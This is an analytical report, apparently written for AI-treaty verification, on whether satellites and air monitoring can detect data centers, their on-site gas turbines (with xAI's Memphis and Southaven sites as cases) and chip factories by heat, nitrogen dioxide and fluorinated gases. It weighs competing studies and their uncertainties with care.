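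A data center's chillers don't appear in this kind of inventory. At 40°C they are about three times as bright at 1.6 micrometers as the ground around them, but still too faint to detect. Gas turbine exhaust is much hotter, so thermal images are more useful for sites that generate their own power.

A large cement kiln is a good comparison because it uses about as much power as the 100 MW data center. A kiln that produces 3,000 tonnes a day of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, burns roughly 115 MW of fuel. The material inside reaches about 1,450°C. The kiln's steel shell, a rotating tube some 60 meters long, usually stands in the open and can be around 300°C. If the whole shell were that hot and fell inside one Landsat pixel, it would fill only about 3 percent of the pixel but raise the measured temperature by 10 to 15°C, compared with 2.7°C for the fifty chillers.

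In 2025 a classifier for cement plants was 90.6 percent accurate, but accuracy depends on the mix of sites in the test. If only one site in ten were a cement plant, a program that labeled every site "not cement" would be 90 percent accurate. Someone looking for cement plants would want to know what share of them the classifier missed and how many other factories it wrongly flagged.

SatVu also chose hot sites for the first pictures from HotSat-2. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) shows two oil refineries and a plant that liquefies natural gas. The satellite photographed the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on April 25, two days before the government announced its first products refined from domestic crude. A thermal image can be useful here because an ordinary photograph might not show whether a refinery was running. The company also says the Gorgon gas plant in Australia was running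 at 50 percent of capacity, but gives no calculation or production figures to support this.

### The Rockdale bitcoin mine

In December 2025 SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Parts of the site, including rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, appear warmer than others. SatVu interprets the warm parts as active and the others as dormant. This interpretation is reasonable, and the thermal image improves on ordinary satellite photographs, in which a running transformer looks the same as one that is switched off.

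The company says the image shows "near-real-time activity", but this is doubtful because HotSat-1 had stopped working two years earlier and HotSat-2 was still on the ground. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* concludes that the picture most likely dates from 2023. SatVu didn't name the mine, but the article says the Riot Platforms mine, which it calls the largest in the country at 700 MW, is in Rockdale.

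SatVu also says such images show how energy use changes over time and whether new phases are starting up as planned, but a single image can't show either. The release gives no estimate of the mine's load and no comparison with its electricity records, so it doesn't show how well heat tracks power use.

A month later, SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), written for investors, went further, saying that the company's satellites can capture the moment a data center starts running, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. This is plausible, because the change from cold to warm equipment is the easiest to detect, and the refinery in Cuba is a similar case. But the only data center pictured is the mine in Rockdale, and the article gives no example of a start date that SatVu detected and later confirmed. It also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", but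 infrared sensors can't see through cloud, so a week of overcast skies could hide the switch-on.

### The data heat island study

Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) make a much bolder claim in *The data heat island effect*, and it is the most widely reported claim about heat from data centers. They conclude that the land around a data center warms by about 2°C when the site starts operating, and that the effect reaches as far as 10 km. If this were true, anyone could detect a new data center in coarse, publicly available satellite data, even from the temperature of land kilometers away from it.

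The researchers started with a database of more than 11,000 data centers. They kept only the 8,472 outside dense urban areas, to reduce the influence of other human activity, and 6,733 remained after they removed problematic data. They took land surface temperatures for 2004 to 2024 from MODIS, an older NASA sensor with thermal pixels about 1 km across, using a version of the data reprocessed to 500 meters. For each site, they calculated monthly averages, removed seasonal effects and lined up the records so that month zero was the start of operations. They then subtracted the average temperature of the preceding five years.

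The average difference jumped to 2.07°C at month zero, with rises at individual sites ranging from 0.3°C to 9.1°C. The baseline made little difference, as the average was 2.03°C compared with the previous year and 2.12°C compared with the previous ten. In rings around the sites, the average rise was 1°C at 4.5 km and about 30 percent of its peak by 7 km. The researchers counted 343 million people living within 10 km of the sites.

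The paper attributes the warming to heat from the computers, and most of its proposed remedies would reduce the computers' energy use. But it has no comparison group, such as warehouses built in the same years. Its sample is also much broader than the title suggests. It calls the sites "AI hyperscalers", although few data centers that opened between 2004 and 2024 were built for AI.

### Roofs or waste heat?

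Andy Masley, who writes about the environmental effects of AI, argues that the satellites were just detecting new buildings. On a sunny day, roofs and pavement can be 20 to 35°C hotter than the grass they replaced. A 500-meter pixel covers 250,000 square meters, so 25,000 square meters of roof and parking lot, 20°C hotter than grass, would raise the pixel's average temperature by 2°C even if every computer inside were off. At the same temperature difference, 112,500 square meters of roof and pavement would account for the 9°C extreme. He suggests that the warming farther away comes from the roads, warehouses and housing that tend to go up in the same areas.

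Masley also checked whether waste heat could explain the warming. The study's graph shows a rise of about 1.5°C across a circle of 1.6 km radius. Maintaining that rise would take at least 15 watts per square meter, but a 100 MW data center could supply only 12.5 even if all its heat went into the ground. He guesses that 2 to 5 percent of the heat goes there, which would warm the surface by 0.02 to 0.05°C.

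Even this is too generous to the study, because few of its sites were anywhere near 100 MW. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centers used about 415 million megawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 GW. If the study's 6,733 sites had used all of it, they would have averaged 7 MW each. Warming a circle of 4.5 km radius by 1°C takes at least 640 MW, about ninety times as much, so waste heat can't explain the reported reach.

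The paper left out dense urban areas, which is its main protection against Masley's objection. That removes many old buildings from the comparison, but not the data center's own roof or the new development around it. Using rural sites might even make the problem worse, because a building there is more likely to replace vegetation.

The researchers have better evidence in how suddenly the temperature jumps. Construction takes a year or more, so new surfaces should warm a pixel gradually, starting well before the computers are turned on. Masley first explained the jump by suggesting that roofs and parking lots are built at the end of construction. He withdrew the part about roofs after people who knew more about building told him that a finished roof is often cooler than a construction site. He now calls the jump a mystery.

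The warming pattern is hard to explain with waste heat too. Operators usually fill a data center with machines over months or years, so its heat should build up slowly, but the average temperature rise in the study is flat after about a month. The sites also differ enormously in power, yet most of the temperature rises fall in a narrow range, about 1.5 to 2.4°C.

The smallest rise was 0.3°C, so no site was cooler than its five-year average. This suggests that some step in the data processing shaped the result, because weather alone can make a month a degree or two warmer or cooler than usual at a given place. Among thousands of sites, some must have opened during a cold spell, and at least a few of those should have been cooler than average. The researchers say they removed seasonal effects and outliers but don't describe how. Masley points out that the work they cite for their temperature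 data describes a European product with 250-meter pixels, not a global one with 500-meter pixels.

The figure of 343 million people is even weaker. Many data centers are within 10 km of one another, as in Loudoun County, Virginia, so Masley suspects the count includes the same residents several times. A warmer surface also doesn't mean that people nearby felt warmer air. Masley cites later measurements taken downwind of data centers, which found slightly warmer air close to the buildings and almost no difference a little farther away.

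### How to settle it

The simplest test would compare data centers with warehouses of similar size that went up in the same region and the same years:

warming from waste heat = change at data centers − change at matched warehouses

If the data centers warmed by 2.0°C and the warehouses by 1.9°C, the computers could account for at most about 0.1°C. The buildings would have to match in roof color and paving as well as size, because a white roof can be tens of degrees cooler than a black one in the sun.

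Researchers could also compare the same building before and after its computers are switched on, using only data from after the roof and parking lots are finished. Epoch AI usually assumes 150 days between a finished roof and operation, which gives about five monthly averages with the building in place and the computers off. Halls that stood empty for a year while waiting for a grid connection would be better test cases. The comparison also requires accurate opening dates. Masley doubts that the study had them, because the database may record the end of construction as the start of operations.

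Night images would help distinguish the two explanations, since a roof loses most of its extra warmth after sunset while the computers keep running. MODIS also passes over at night, so the data already exist. If waste heat were the cause, the rise should also be larger at sites that use more power.

Bitcoin mines may offer the cleanest experiment, because they can cut nearly all their load within minutes while the roof and pavement stay the same. SatVu could photograph the Rockdale mine on a normal night and again on a night of similar weather when high prices had shut it down. HotSat-2 passes at around noon and midnight, but Texas prices often peak in the early evening, so the company might have to wait for a winter cold spell that keeps the machines off overnight. With enough pairs of images and the mine owner's hourly electricity records, SatVu could work out how many megawatts a given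 amount of warmth represents, at least for that mine.

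## What does the exhaust of on-site power plants show?

Gas turbines are hot enough to stand out in a thermal image, and their exhaust carries pollutants that some satellites can measure. Both signs are becoming more common because many developers now build their own power plants instead of waiting for the grid. A grid connection can take up to seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid* by the energy data company Cleanview. Cleanview also estimates that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. At that rate, opening a 500 MW site two years early would bring in at least $10 billion.

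### How many data centers will make their own power?

Michael Thomas, Cleanview's chief executive, counts 59 American data centers with plans to generate their own electricity. Their combined capacity is about 90 GW, more than 25 percent of the data center capacity planned in the country. Cleanview's earlier count was 46 sites with 56 GW, or roughly 30 percent. The share fell even though the capacity rose by 60 percent, because total planned data center capacity grew faster.

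About three-quarters of this power would come from natural gas, according to a Cleanview report cited in Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. Turbines are scarce, so some developers are using gas generators on trucks and turbines from aircraft or cruise ships, as E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* describes.

Most of this capacity is still only proposed. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) counts 189 GW of American gas capacity in development to power data centers directly. More than half of the data center projects have no named turbine or engine manufacturer, according to Global Energy Monitor (2026), the research group that published the count. Martos told Axios it is nearly impossible to guess which proposals have a real chance (*A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe*, 2026).

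About 2 GW of on-site gas generation was running at data centers worldwide in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* forecasts 5 to 13 GW of on-site capacity by the end of 2027, depending on delays.

### Less on the meter, more in the air

On-site generation keeps some or all of a data center's load off the utility's meters, but it adds turbines, exhaust stacks, a fuel supply and more heat. A small gas turbine turns perhaps 37 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so generating 1,000 MW takes about 2,700 MW of fuel. Nearly all of that ends up as heat, while a site that gets the same power from elsewhere gives off 1,000 MW.

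The fuel supply may be the best public clue to how much power such a site uses. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, studied the plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers Colossus 2. They found in the gas pipeline owner's federal filings that the capacity under contract for the site rose on May 7, 2026, the same month that the plant's turbines reached 1.5 GW. The pipeline owner also posts its scheduled daily deliveries. An analyst can multiply the energy in that gas by the turbines' efficiency to estimate their electrical output. Pollution controls don't affect this estimate much, but few analysts outside the United States could make it, because it depends on American disclosure rules.

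### Measuring nitrogen dioxide from orbit

The flame in a turbine is hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide, together called nitrogen oxides or NOx. Most NOx leaves the stack as nitric oxide, then turns into nitrogen dioxide as it mixes with ozone in the air.

Nitrogen dioxide absorbs violet and blue light in a distinctive pattern. A satellite spectrometer measures sunlight that has passed down through the air and reflected back up, and the strength of the pattern shows how many molecules were in the light's path. Software converts this into a vertical column, the number of molecules above each square centimeter of ground. The method needs daylight and a fairly clear sky, and a column doesn't show how much of the gas is at breathing height.

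NASA's TEMPO instrument observes North America every daylight hour, with pixels of roughly 2 by 4.5 km. The European instrument TROPOMI covers the whole world but passes only once a day and has larger pixels. Since a power plant is much smaller than a pixel, both instruments measure its exhaust together with pollution from everything else nearby, which in Memphis includes traffic, an oil refinery and an airport.

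The amount of gas over a site also depends on the wind. The same turbines leave twice as much nitrogen dioxide in each kilometer of their plume when the wind is half as fast. To estimate emissions, an analyst has to multiply by the wind speed:

NOx emission rate = nitrogen dioxide per kilometer of plume × wind speed × 1.38

The factor of 1.38 accounts for nitric oxide, which the satellite doesn't measure. For example, if a plume contains 10 kg of nitrogen dioxide per kilometer and the wind blows at 10 km per hour, the source emits 138 kg of nitrogen oxides per hour.

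One satellite pass is usually too noisy to measure a plant's emissions. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) rotated two weeks of TEMPO images of Southaven to align the wind direction, then averaged them. This preserved the plume while reducing random noise. They subtracted similar images from before the turbines arrived to remove the rest of Memphis's pollution from the averaged image. They also tested the method on seven power plants that have instruments in their stacks. The method's estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so they multiplied their Southaven results by that number.

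### Why not measure carbon dioxide or methane?

Carbon dioxide would be a better guide to power, because it depends on how much fuel the turbines burn and ordinary pollution controls don't remove it, but the air already contains so much that the turbines add relatively little. WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA’s largest coal plant for climate pollution* gives an estimate of 7 to 8 million tons a year for the Southaven turbines as of July 2026 if they ran full time, or nearly 800 tonnes an hour. In a plume 5 km wide, with a wind of 3 meters per second, this would add about 14 tonnes per square kilometer to the roughly 6,600 tonnes already there, an increase of 0.2 percent.

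The same article estimates from the company's data that the turbines emit about 4,400 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That would add about 6 kg of nitrogen dioxide per square kilometer of plume, compared with the usual 1.7 kg over that part of Memphis. Nitrogen dioxide is far easier to detect because it lasts only hours in the air, so little of it builds up.

Methane is less useful for estimating power because turbines burn nearly all of it, and the amount that escapes depends more on leaks and poor combustion than on power. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* says that a video of the first Colossus site supports the claim that the site emits methane and other pollutants. A video can show that gas is escaping, but not how much.

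### Three findings about Colossus in Memphis

In January 2025 xAI applied for air permits for 15 permanent gas turbines at the first Colossus site. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, commissioned a flight over the site. Thermal images showed heat coming from 33 of the site's 35 turbines. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) reports that the mayor of Memphis had said that month that only 15 were in use.

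The images are good evidence that far more than 15 turbines were in use on the day of the flight, but some of the 33 may have been idling or cooling down. The images also don't show how much of the fleet's 421 MW capacity was in use.

In the University of Tennessee analysis for TIME, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun used public satellite data to compare nitrogen dioxide in South Memphis before and after June 2024. The average rose by 3 percent, but peak levels rose by 79 percent immediately around the data center and by 9 percent in Boxtown, a nearby neighborhood. Fu and Sun thought the changes probably came from both xAI and the nearby Allen gas power plant, which had been running more.

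Batbaatar and colleagues at the University of Memphis concluded in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* that air quality had barely changed. They put the emissions xAI had reported into a computer model of how pollution spreads. The model predicted about 1 percent more fine particles in Boxtown, 4 km from the site, and in another neighborhood 11 km away, with nitrogen dioxide well below national limits. Satellite estimates of fine particles showed no significant change, and two days of air sampling in June 2025 roughly matched the model.

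These findings could all be true, because a plume is narrow and moves with the wind, so it can cause high peaks while hardly affecting the average. If it raises nitrogen dioxide at one spot by 60 percent on one day in twenty and has no effect on the other days, the average there rises by 3 percent. Two days of sampling could easily miss the plume.

Fine particles are also a poor way to tell whether turbines are running. The proposed permit for a permanent plant in Southaven allowed nearly 20 tons of fine particles a year, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026). The final permit's annual limits for nitrogen oxides add up to about 400 tons.

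Another weakness of the Memphis model is that it relied on xAI for its inputs. The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality* reports that the result holds only if the company's claims are accurate. If more turbines were running than xAI reported, the model underestimated their effect.

The 79 percent figure is weak evidence too, because a peak depends on a few unusual days, and calm weather or the Allen plant could have caused some of them. Manufacturers' data suggest that the 35 turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis* reports that this exceeds the combined emissions of a nearby refinery, chemical plant, gas power plant and the Memphis airport. But it is only 125 to 205 kg an hour, not far above the smallest source that satellites can detect, so a small rise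 in the average is about what one would expect.

### The power plant in Southaven

Southaven is a clearer case because the plant there became much larger. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines wouldn't need air permits because each was mounted on a trailer and would stay less than 12 months. The first arrived in August.

Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the plant in late January 2026 and found 15 of 27 turbines running. State records showed that 18 had been used since November, so the drone images did not show every turbine used over that period.

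In April the civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI. Its complaint describes at least 27 turbines with at least 495 MW of capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Qiang and colleagues, who had the state's later list of every unit, put April's capacity at 1.0 GW, so even opponents who were watching the site closely were counting only about half of it. The state counted 46 turbines in May, 60 in June and 69 by July.

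The table shows the plant's growth alongside the rise in nitrogen dioxide that Qiang and colleagues measured with TEMPO. They took the average nitrogen dioxide column within 5 km of the turbines, subtracted the column in similar areas 10 to 20 km away, and compared the result with the same months of 2024. The units are 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimeter, and the usual column near the site in spring and early summer was about 2.2.

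| Date | Turbine capacity | Rise in nitrogen dioxide since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to March 2026 | Under 0.7 GW | Small |
| April 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.61 |
| May to July 2026 | 1.5 to 1.8 GW | 1.07 to 1.49 |
| August and September 2026 | About 1.8 GW at first | 2.68 |

Several checks suggest that the turbines were the cause. The extra gas extended downwind of the plant, faded with distance and built up when the wind was weak. Two other gas power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it. The researchers also applied the method to a large data center under construction in Louisiana and found no increase, so construction alone doesn't explain the result.

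They then tested whether the plant would stand out to someone who didn't know where to look. Among 656 American urban locations, Southaven had by far the most unusual increase. A separate search of the whole contiguous United States ranked it first or second under every setting that allowed a ranking. When it ranked second, a wildfire in Colorado ranked first.

This result is impressive, but it came late. The researchers estimate that the change became detectable in May 2026, nine months after the first turbines arrived. Gauld and colleagues found a plume earlier, in December 2025, but their search started from the plant's known location. A search for such changes also finds large new fires and engines of all kinds, and an analyst would still have to work out that this source served a data center.

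The legal dispute over the turbines affects what outsiders can learn. In March 2026 the state approved 41 permanent turbines at the site, with a total capacity of around 1,200 MW. Their permit requires continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides, which the temporary turbines don't have. On July 30 a state commission let 13 of the temporary turbines stay until the end of the year. But on October 19 a federal court rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the NAACP's lawsuit, and on October 30 a judge of the same court refused to dismiss it and ruled that the temporary turbines are not exempt from permits as "mobile sources".

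### From exhaust to megawatts

Both satellite studies found that the plant's pollution rose sharply, but their estimates of how much it emits differ by a factor of four. Gauld and colleagues estimate an average of 870 ± 165 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour after February 2026. Qiang and colleagues give 216 kg an hour from April to July, which they calculated by adding up each turbine's expected emissions, based on its model and hours of operation, rather than from satellite data.

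Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines without advanced pollution controls emit 0.46 kg per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the higher figure of 870 kg an hour would imply an output of about 1,890 MW, more than the combined capacity of all the turbines on the site in July. The researchers' own figure of 216 kg an hour implies an average output of only about 590 MW.

The gas deliveries support the lower figure. From mid-July to September they imply 181 to 309 kg an hour, whereas Gauld and colleagues estimate that emissions peaked at about 1,250 kg an hour in August. But both lower estimates assume that the turbines run as cleanly as similar ones in tests. Most of the turbines in Southaven limit nitrogen oxides by injecting water into the flame, and if that worked badly, emissions could be higher for the same amount of gas. The correction factor of 1.78 may also be too high for a site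 in a city, since it came from isolated power plants. Even without it, though, the satellite estimate would be 489 kg an hour, more than twice the lower figure. Testing the stacks in Southaven would probably resolve the disagreement.

### How large does a power plant have to be?

Qiang and colleagues calculate that they could have detected a source of about 100 kg an hour in Southaven. This is close to an earlier limit for TROPOMI. Steffen Beirle and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it could detect a point source of about 400 kg an hour, or about 110 under ideal conditions. The capacity needed is then:

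detectable output = detection limit ÷ emissions per megawatt-hour

What the exhaust shows depends mostly on whether the turbines have selective catalytic reduction (SCR). SCR adds ammonia to the exhaust, and a catalyst helps the ammonia turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

| Type of turbine | NOx per megawatt-hour | Output needed at 100 kg an hour | Output needed at 400 kg an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
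| Without SCR, Southaven estimate | 0.46 kg | 220 MW | 870 MW |
| With SCR, at the Southaven permit limit | 0.04 kg | 2,500 MW | 10,000 MW |
| With SCR, as tested in Abilene, Texas | 0.02 kg | 5,000 MW | 20,000 MW |

These figures are for power generated, not installed capacity. The Southaven turbines ran at less than half their capacity on average, so a fleet run at the same level without SCR would need roughly 500 MW of installed turbines to reach the lower limit. The site had about 495 MW when Gauld and colleagues first detected its plume, which fits this estimate.

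A new plant of this size would be easiest to spot in a rural area with clean air and little cloud, and harder in an industrial city that already has many sources. Someone with years of earlier images of the exact location could probably detect a smaller plant.

Cleaner turbines would hide most of this signature. Gauld and colleagues calculate that the 41 permanent turbines in Southaven should emit about 47 kg an hour, too little for their method to detect. If those turbines replace the temporary ones as planned, the plume could disappear from satellite images while the data center keeps running at full power. The stacks would still be hot, and the pipeline would still deliver gas. Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates emissions plant by plant, uses vapor from cooling towers and exhaust scrubbers to tell whether some power plants are running, but simple gas turbines have neither cooling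 towers nor scrubbers.

### Power without exhaust

Solar panels, wind turbines, hydroelectric dams and nuclear reactors produce no combustion exhaust. Batteries don't either, though a power plant that charges them may. Fuel cells that run on natural gas emit very little nitrogen oxide because they don't burn the fuel, but they still release carbon dioxide and heat. A data center that buys all its power from the grid has no exhaust of its own except when it runs its backup generators.

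Most of these sources are conspicuous in other ways. An average of 1 GW of solar power takes about 4 GW of panels in a sunny place, covering roughly 100 square kilometers, plus enough batteries to last the night. A reactor releases about twice as much energy in waste heat as it produces in electricity. Grid power is the easiest way to avoid exhaust, but it requires transmission lines, substations and utility meters, which a site with its own turbines can do without.

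## Can a chip factory be found by its gases, water and power?

A chip plant that buys its power from the grid has little turbine exhaust for a satellite to measure, but it releases other, much rarer gases and a lot of chemically distinctive waste water. Finding such plants matters to a possible AI treaty because Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors follow AI chips from the factory onward, and a secret factory would defeat that plan.

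### What a chip plant uses and releases

A chip plant builds circuits in layers on thin silicon disks called wafers. For each layer, lithography machines print a pattern with light, and other machines deposit, etch and polish the material. Dust can ruin a chip, so fans blow filtered air through the clean rooms day and night. This is one reason the plant's electricity use is nearly constant.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, publishes the most useful figures. Its *2025 Sustainability Report* gives its annual energy use as 30,990 GWh. Purchased electricity made up 92.8 percent of that, an average load of 3.3 GW. Each layer printed on a 12-inch wafer took about 34.7 kWh. At that rate, a plant that processes 30,000 wafers a month and prints 80 layers on each would use about 1,000 GWh a year, an average load of 114 MW. A leading-edge plant would probably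 need more, because its layers take more energy than the company's average.

TSMC's plants in Taiwan used about 25,800 GWh of electricity, roughly 9 percent of the island's total. Digital Citizen's *Taiwan’s Proposed Energy Law Could Force TSMC to Build More Power* also gives 9 percent, for 2024, but it counts the company's worldwide consumption as if it were all in Taiwan, so the true share that year was slightly lower. S&P Global Ratings, quoted in Taipei Times (2025), put the share at 8.4 percent in 2023 and projected that it would reach 23.7 percent in 2030.

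That projection now looks too high. Eco-Business' *Taiwan raises power demand forecast on AI, chip industry growth* (2026) reports that the government expects demand to grow by 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, 23.7 percent of demand would be about 76,000 GWh in 2030. TrendForce's *AI Demand Drives Semiconductor Electricity Consumption to Double Over Ten Years* (2026) reports the state utility's estimate that the entire chip industry will use 52,000 GWh in 2026 and 110,000 GWh in 2035. If the industry's use grows at a steady rate, it would reach only about 73,000 GWh in 2030.

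The plant also needs ultrapure water to rinse the wafers, and fluorinated gases to etch them and clean the machines. Nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) is the main cleaning gas. *Cross Sections for Electron Collisions with NF3* (2018) describes how electrons in a plasma, an electrically charged gas, break NF3 molecules apart and free the fluorine. The fluorine reacts with silicon left on the chamber walls to form a gas that pumps can remove. Some NF3 passes through intact. *ForgetMeNot* (2025) models these emissions and projects that they will rise as chip features shrink, because finer patterns need more etching and more frequent cleaning.

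Most of the leftover gas never reaches the open air. Abatement equipment heats the exhaust until the molecules break up, then washes out the fluorine with water. TSMC says it destroys 96 percent of its fluorinated greenhouse gases this way. Treatment of the waste water then turns much of the fluorine into solid calcium fluoride.

### How a monitoring station finds a source

Air-monitoring stations in remote places measure a gas's background, its concentration in well-mixed air. When the wind comes from an industrial region, the concentration may rise above the background for hours or days, which researchers call a pollution event. The Gosan station in South Korea is well placed to detect these events. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* reports that the station is on Jeju Island, 100 km south of the Korean mainland and 500 km from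 Shanghai, and that its winds come mostly from the northwest.

To find out where the extra gas came from, researchers run a model of the winds backward. An, Prinn and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China*, traced simulated particles back for 30 days from each sample taken at nine Chinese stations. They counted the particles that had come within 40 meters of the ground, where the air could have picked up emissions. This gives each region a sensitivity, meaning how much the reading at the station would rise for every tonne that the region emitted:

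measured concentration = background + sum of (sensitivity × emissions) over all regions + error

Suppose one tonne a day from a region would raise a station's reading by 0.2 parts per trillion, and the station measures 1 part per trillion above background. If nothing else upwind emits the gas, the region is releasing 5 tonnes a day. In practice many regions contribute, so a computer starts with a first guess of each region's emissions and adjusts the guesses until they fit the measurements as well as possible. An and colleagues based their first guess of where the emissions came from on the brightness of lights at night. The result for each region is a range, because the wind data, the background estimate and the measurements all have errors.

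The maps are coarse. An and colleagues divided an area covering most of Asia into 150 regions. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, a study of another industrial gas, used cells between half a degree and 12 degrees across, or about 55 to 1,300 km north to south. Even the smallest cell could hold dozens of factories.

### The CFC-11 case

CFC-11 is the best test of whether these methods can find undeclared industry. Manufacturers used it to make insulating foam until the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required production to end by 2010. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam still leaked CFC-11, but emissions should have kept falling.

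*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that CFC-11 emissions rose from an average of 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002 to 2012 to 67,000 in 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. The gas's concentration was falling only half as fast as before. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by half, so the extra gas was probably coming from the north.

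After 2012, autumn air samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii that contained more CFC-11 also contained more of other gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. This suggested that the CFC-11 came from the same region, as did models that traced the winds backward.

Montzka and colleagues also considered explanations other than new production. Changes in high-altitude winds could account for up to half of the apparent increase. Old foam was an unlikely source, because the share of its gas escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years. They concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11.

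A year later Matt Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used measurements from Gosan and the Japanese island of Hateruma to find the region the emissions came from. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than before, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. That is roughly half of the apparent global increase in CFC emissions, or all of the real increase if winds explain the other half.

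The study couldn't identify the industry responsible, according to University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. The New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already pointed to Chinese foam makers in the summer of 2018, within weeks of the first paper. Air measurements revealed the emissions, but investigators on the ground traced them to the foam makers.

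The Conversation (2019) reports that the authorities identified and closed some illegal plants. By 2019, eastern China's emissions had fallen to 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes a year, compared with 7,200 ± 1,500 tonnes a year in 2008–2012.

The increase began around 2013. The first paper reporting it appeared in May 2018, more than five years later, and a paper giving a location followed in May 2019. Journal review accounts for only about six months of the delay. Montzka had presented the slowdown at conferences in 2016, but a change in the winds could still have explained it then. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year adds only about half a part per trillion annually to a background of around 230, so it took several years of data to be sure.

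Production in eastern China had started to decline in 2017 or 2018, and the episode was nearly over by the time the public knew the location.

More monitoring stations would help. The Conversation says the case exposed gaps in the global network, and *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* describes two newer sites in Zhejiang province that are more sensitive to nearby emissions than Gosan. But the method can fail to locate the source of a global rise. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* estimates that eastern China's emissions of that gas, another foam ingredient, changed by between −2,900 and +3,800 tonnes a year from 2017 to 2020. The global increase was about 3,000 tonnes, so the region could account for all of it or none.

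### Fluorinated gases in East Asia

CFC-11 was unusually easy to judge because it was banned, so any sustained increase was suspicious. The gases that chip plants emit are legal, their use is growing, and other industries emit them too. The table gives estimates for 2021. Figures for China exclude Taiwan unless stated otherwise.

| Gas | Area | Emissions (tonnes) | Error range | Other important sources |
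|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF3 | China with Taiwan | 1,530 | ± 200 | Displays and solar cells |
| NF3 | South Korea | 650 | ± 100 | Displays and solar cells |
| Sulfur hexafluoride (SF6) | China | 5,100 | 4,800 to 5,400 | Electrical equipment, probably the largest |
| Carbon tetrafluoride (CF4) | China | 8,300 | 7,700 to 8,900 | Aluminium, probably the largest |
| Hexafluoroethane (C2F6) | China | 1,320 | 1,240 to 1,400 | Aluminium and displays |

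NF3 is the best of these markers for chip plants because aluminium smelters and the power grid emit little of it. *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions* reports that global emissions rose from 1,930 tonnes in 2015 to 3,380 in 2021, and that East Asia accounted for about 73 percent of the increase. According to the study, electronics manufacturing, especially of flat-panel displays, will probably raise emissions further, so a rise in NF3 could come from display factories rather than chip plants.

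SF6 is much less useful for finding chip factories, because its main use is to insulate high-voltage switches. An, Prinn and colleagues (2024), in *Sustained growth of sulfur hexafluoride emissions in China inferred from atmospheric observations*, found that China's SF6 emissions had nearly doubled since 2011. That growth mostly reflects an expanding power grid.

CF4 and C2F6 are more informative together. Aluminium smelters usually emit less than 0.1 tonnes of C2F6 for each tonne of CF4, while chip and display factories emit more than 0.4. In northwestern China, where aluminium production is largest, An and colleagues found a ratio close to 0.1. In the east it averaged 0.28. If smelters there emit at exactly 0.1 and electronics factories at exactly 0.4, electronics would account for 60 percent of the region's CF4:

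(0.28 − 0.1) ÷ (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.6

The ratio of C2F6 to CF4 is a good way to tell which industry dominates a region, but it can't distinguish chip plants from display plants. It is also getting less reliable because chip plants are replacing C2F6 with NF3 for cleaning, which lowers their ratio and makes them look more like smelters.

NF3 and SF6 last for centuries in the air. *Fully fluorinated non-carbon compounds NF3 and SF6 as ideal technosignature gases* (2023) proposes them as signs of industry on other planets. On Earth, their long life makes a new factory harder to detect, because decades of earlier emissions have raised the background level.

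### Could they reveal one new plant?

TSMC's *Climate-related Information of Listed Companies* reports that the company's Arizona plant directly emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 28,793 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. That would be only 1.7 tonnes of gas if it were all NF3, which warms the climate about 17,400 times as much as carbon dioxide per tonne, or 3.9 tonnes if it were all CF4. The plant actually emitted less of each gas, because the total includes other greenhouse gases.

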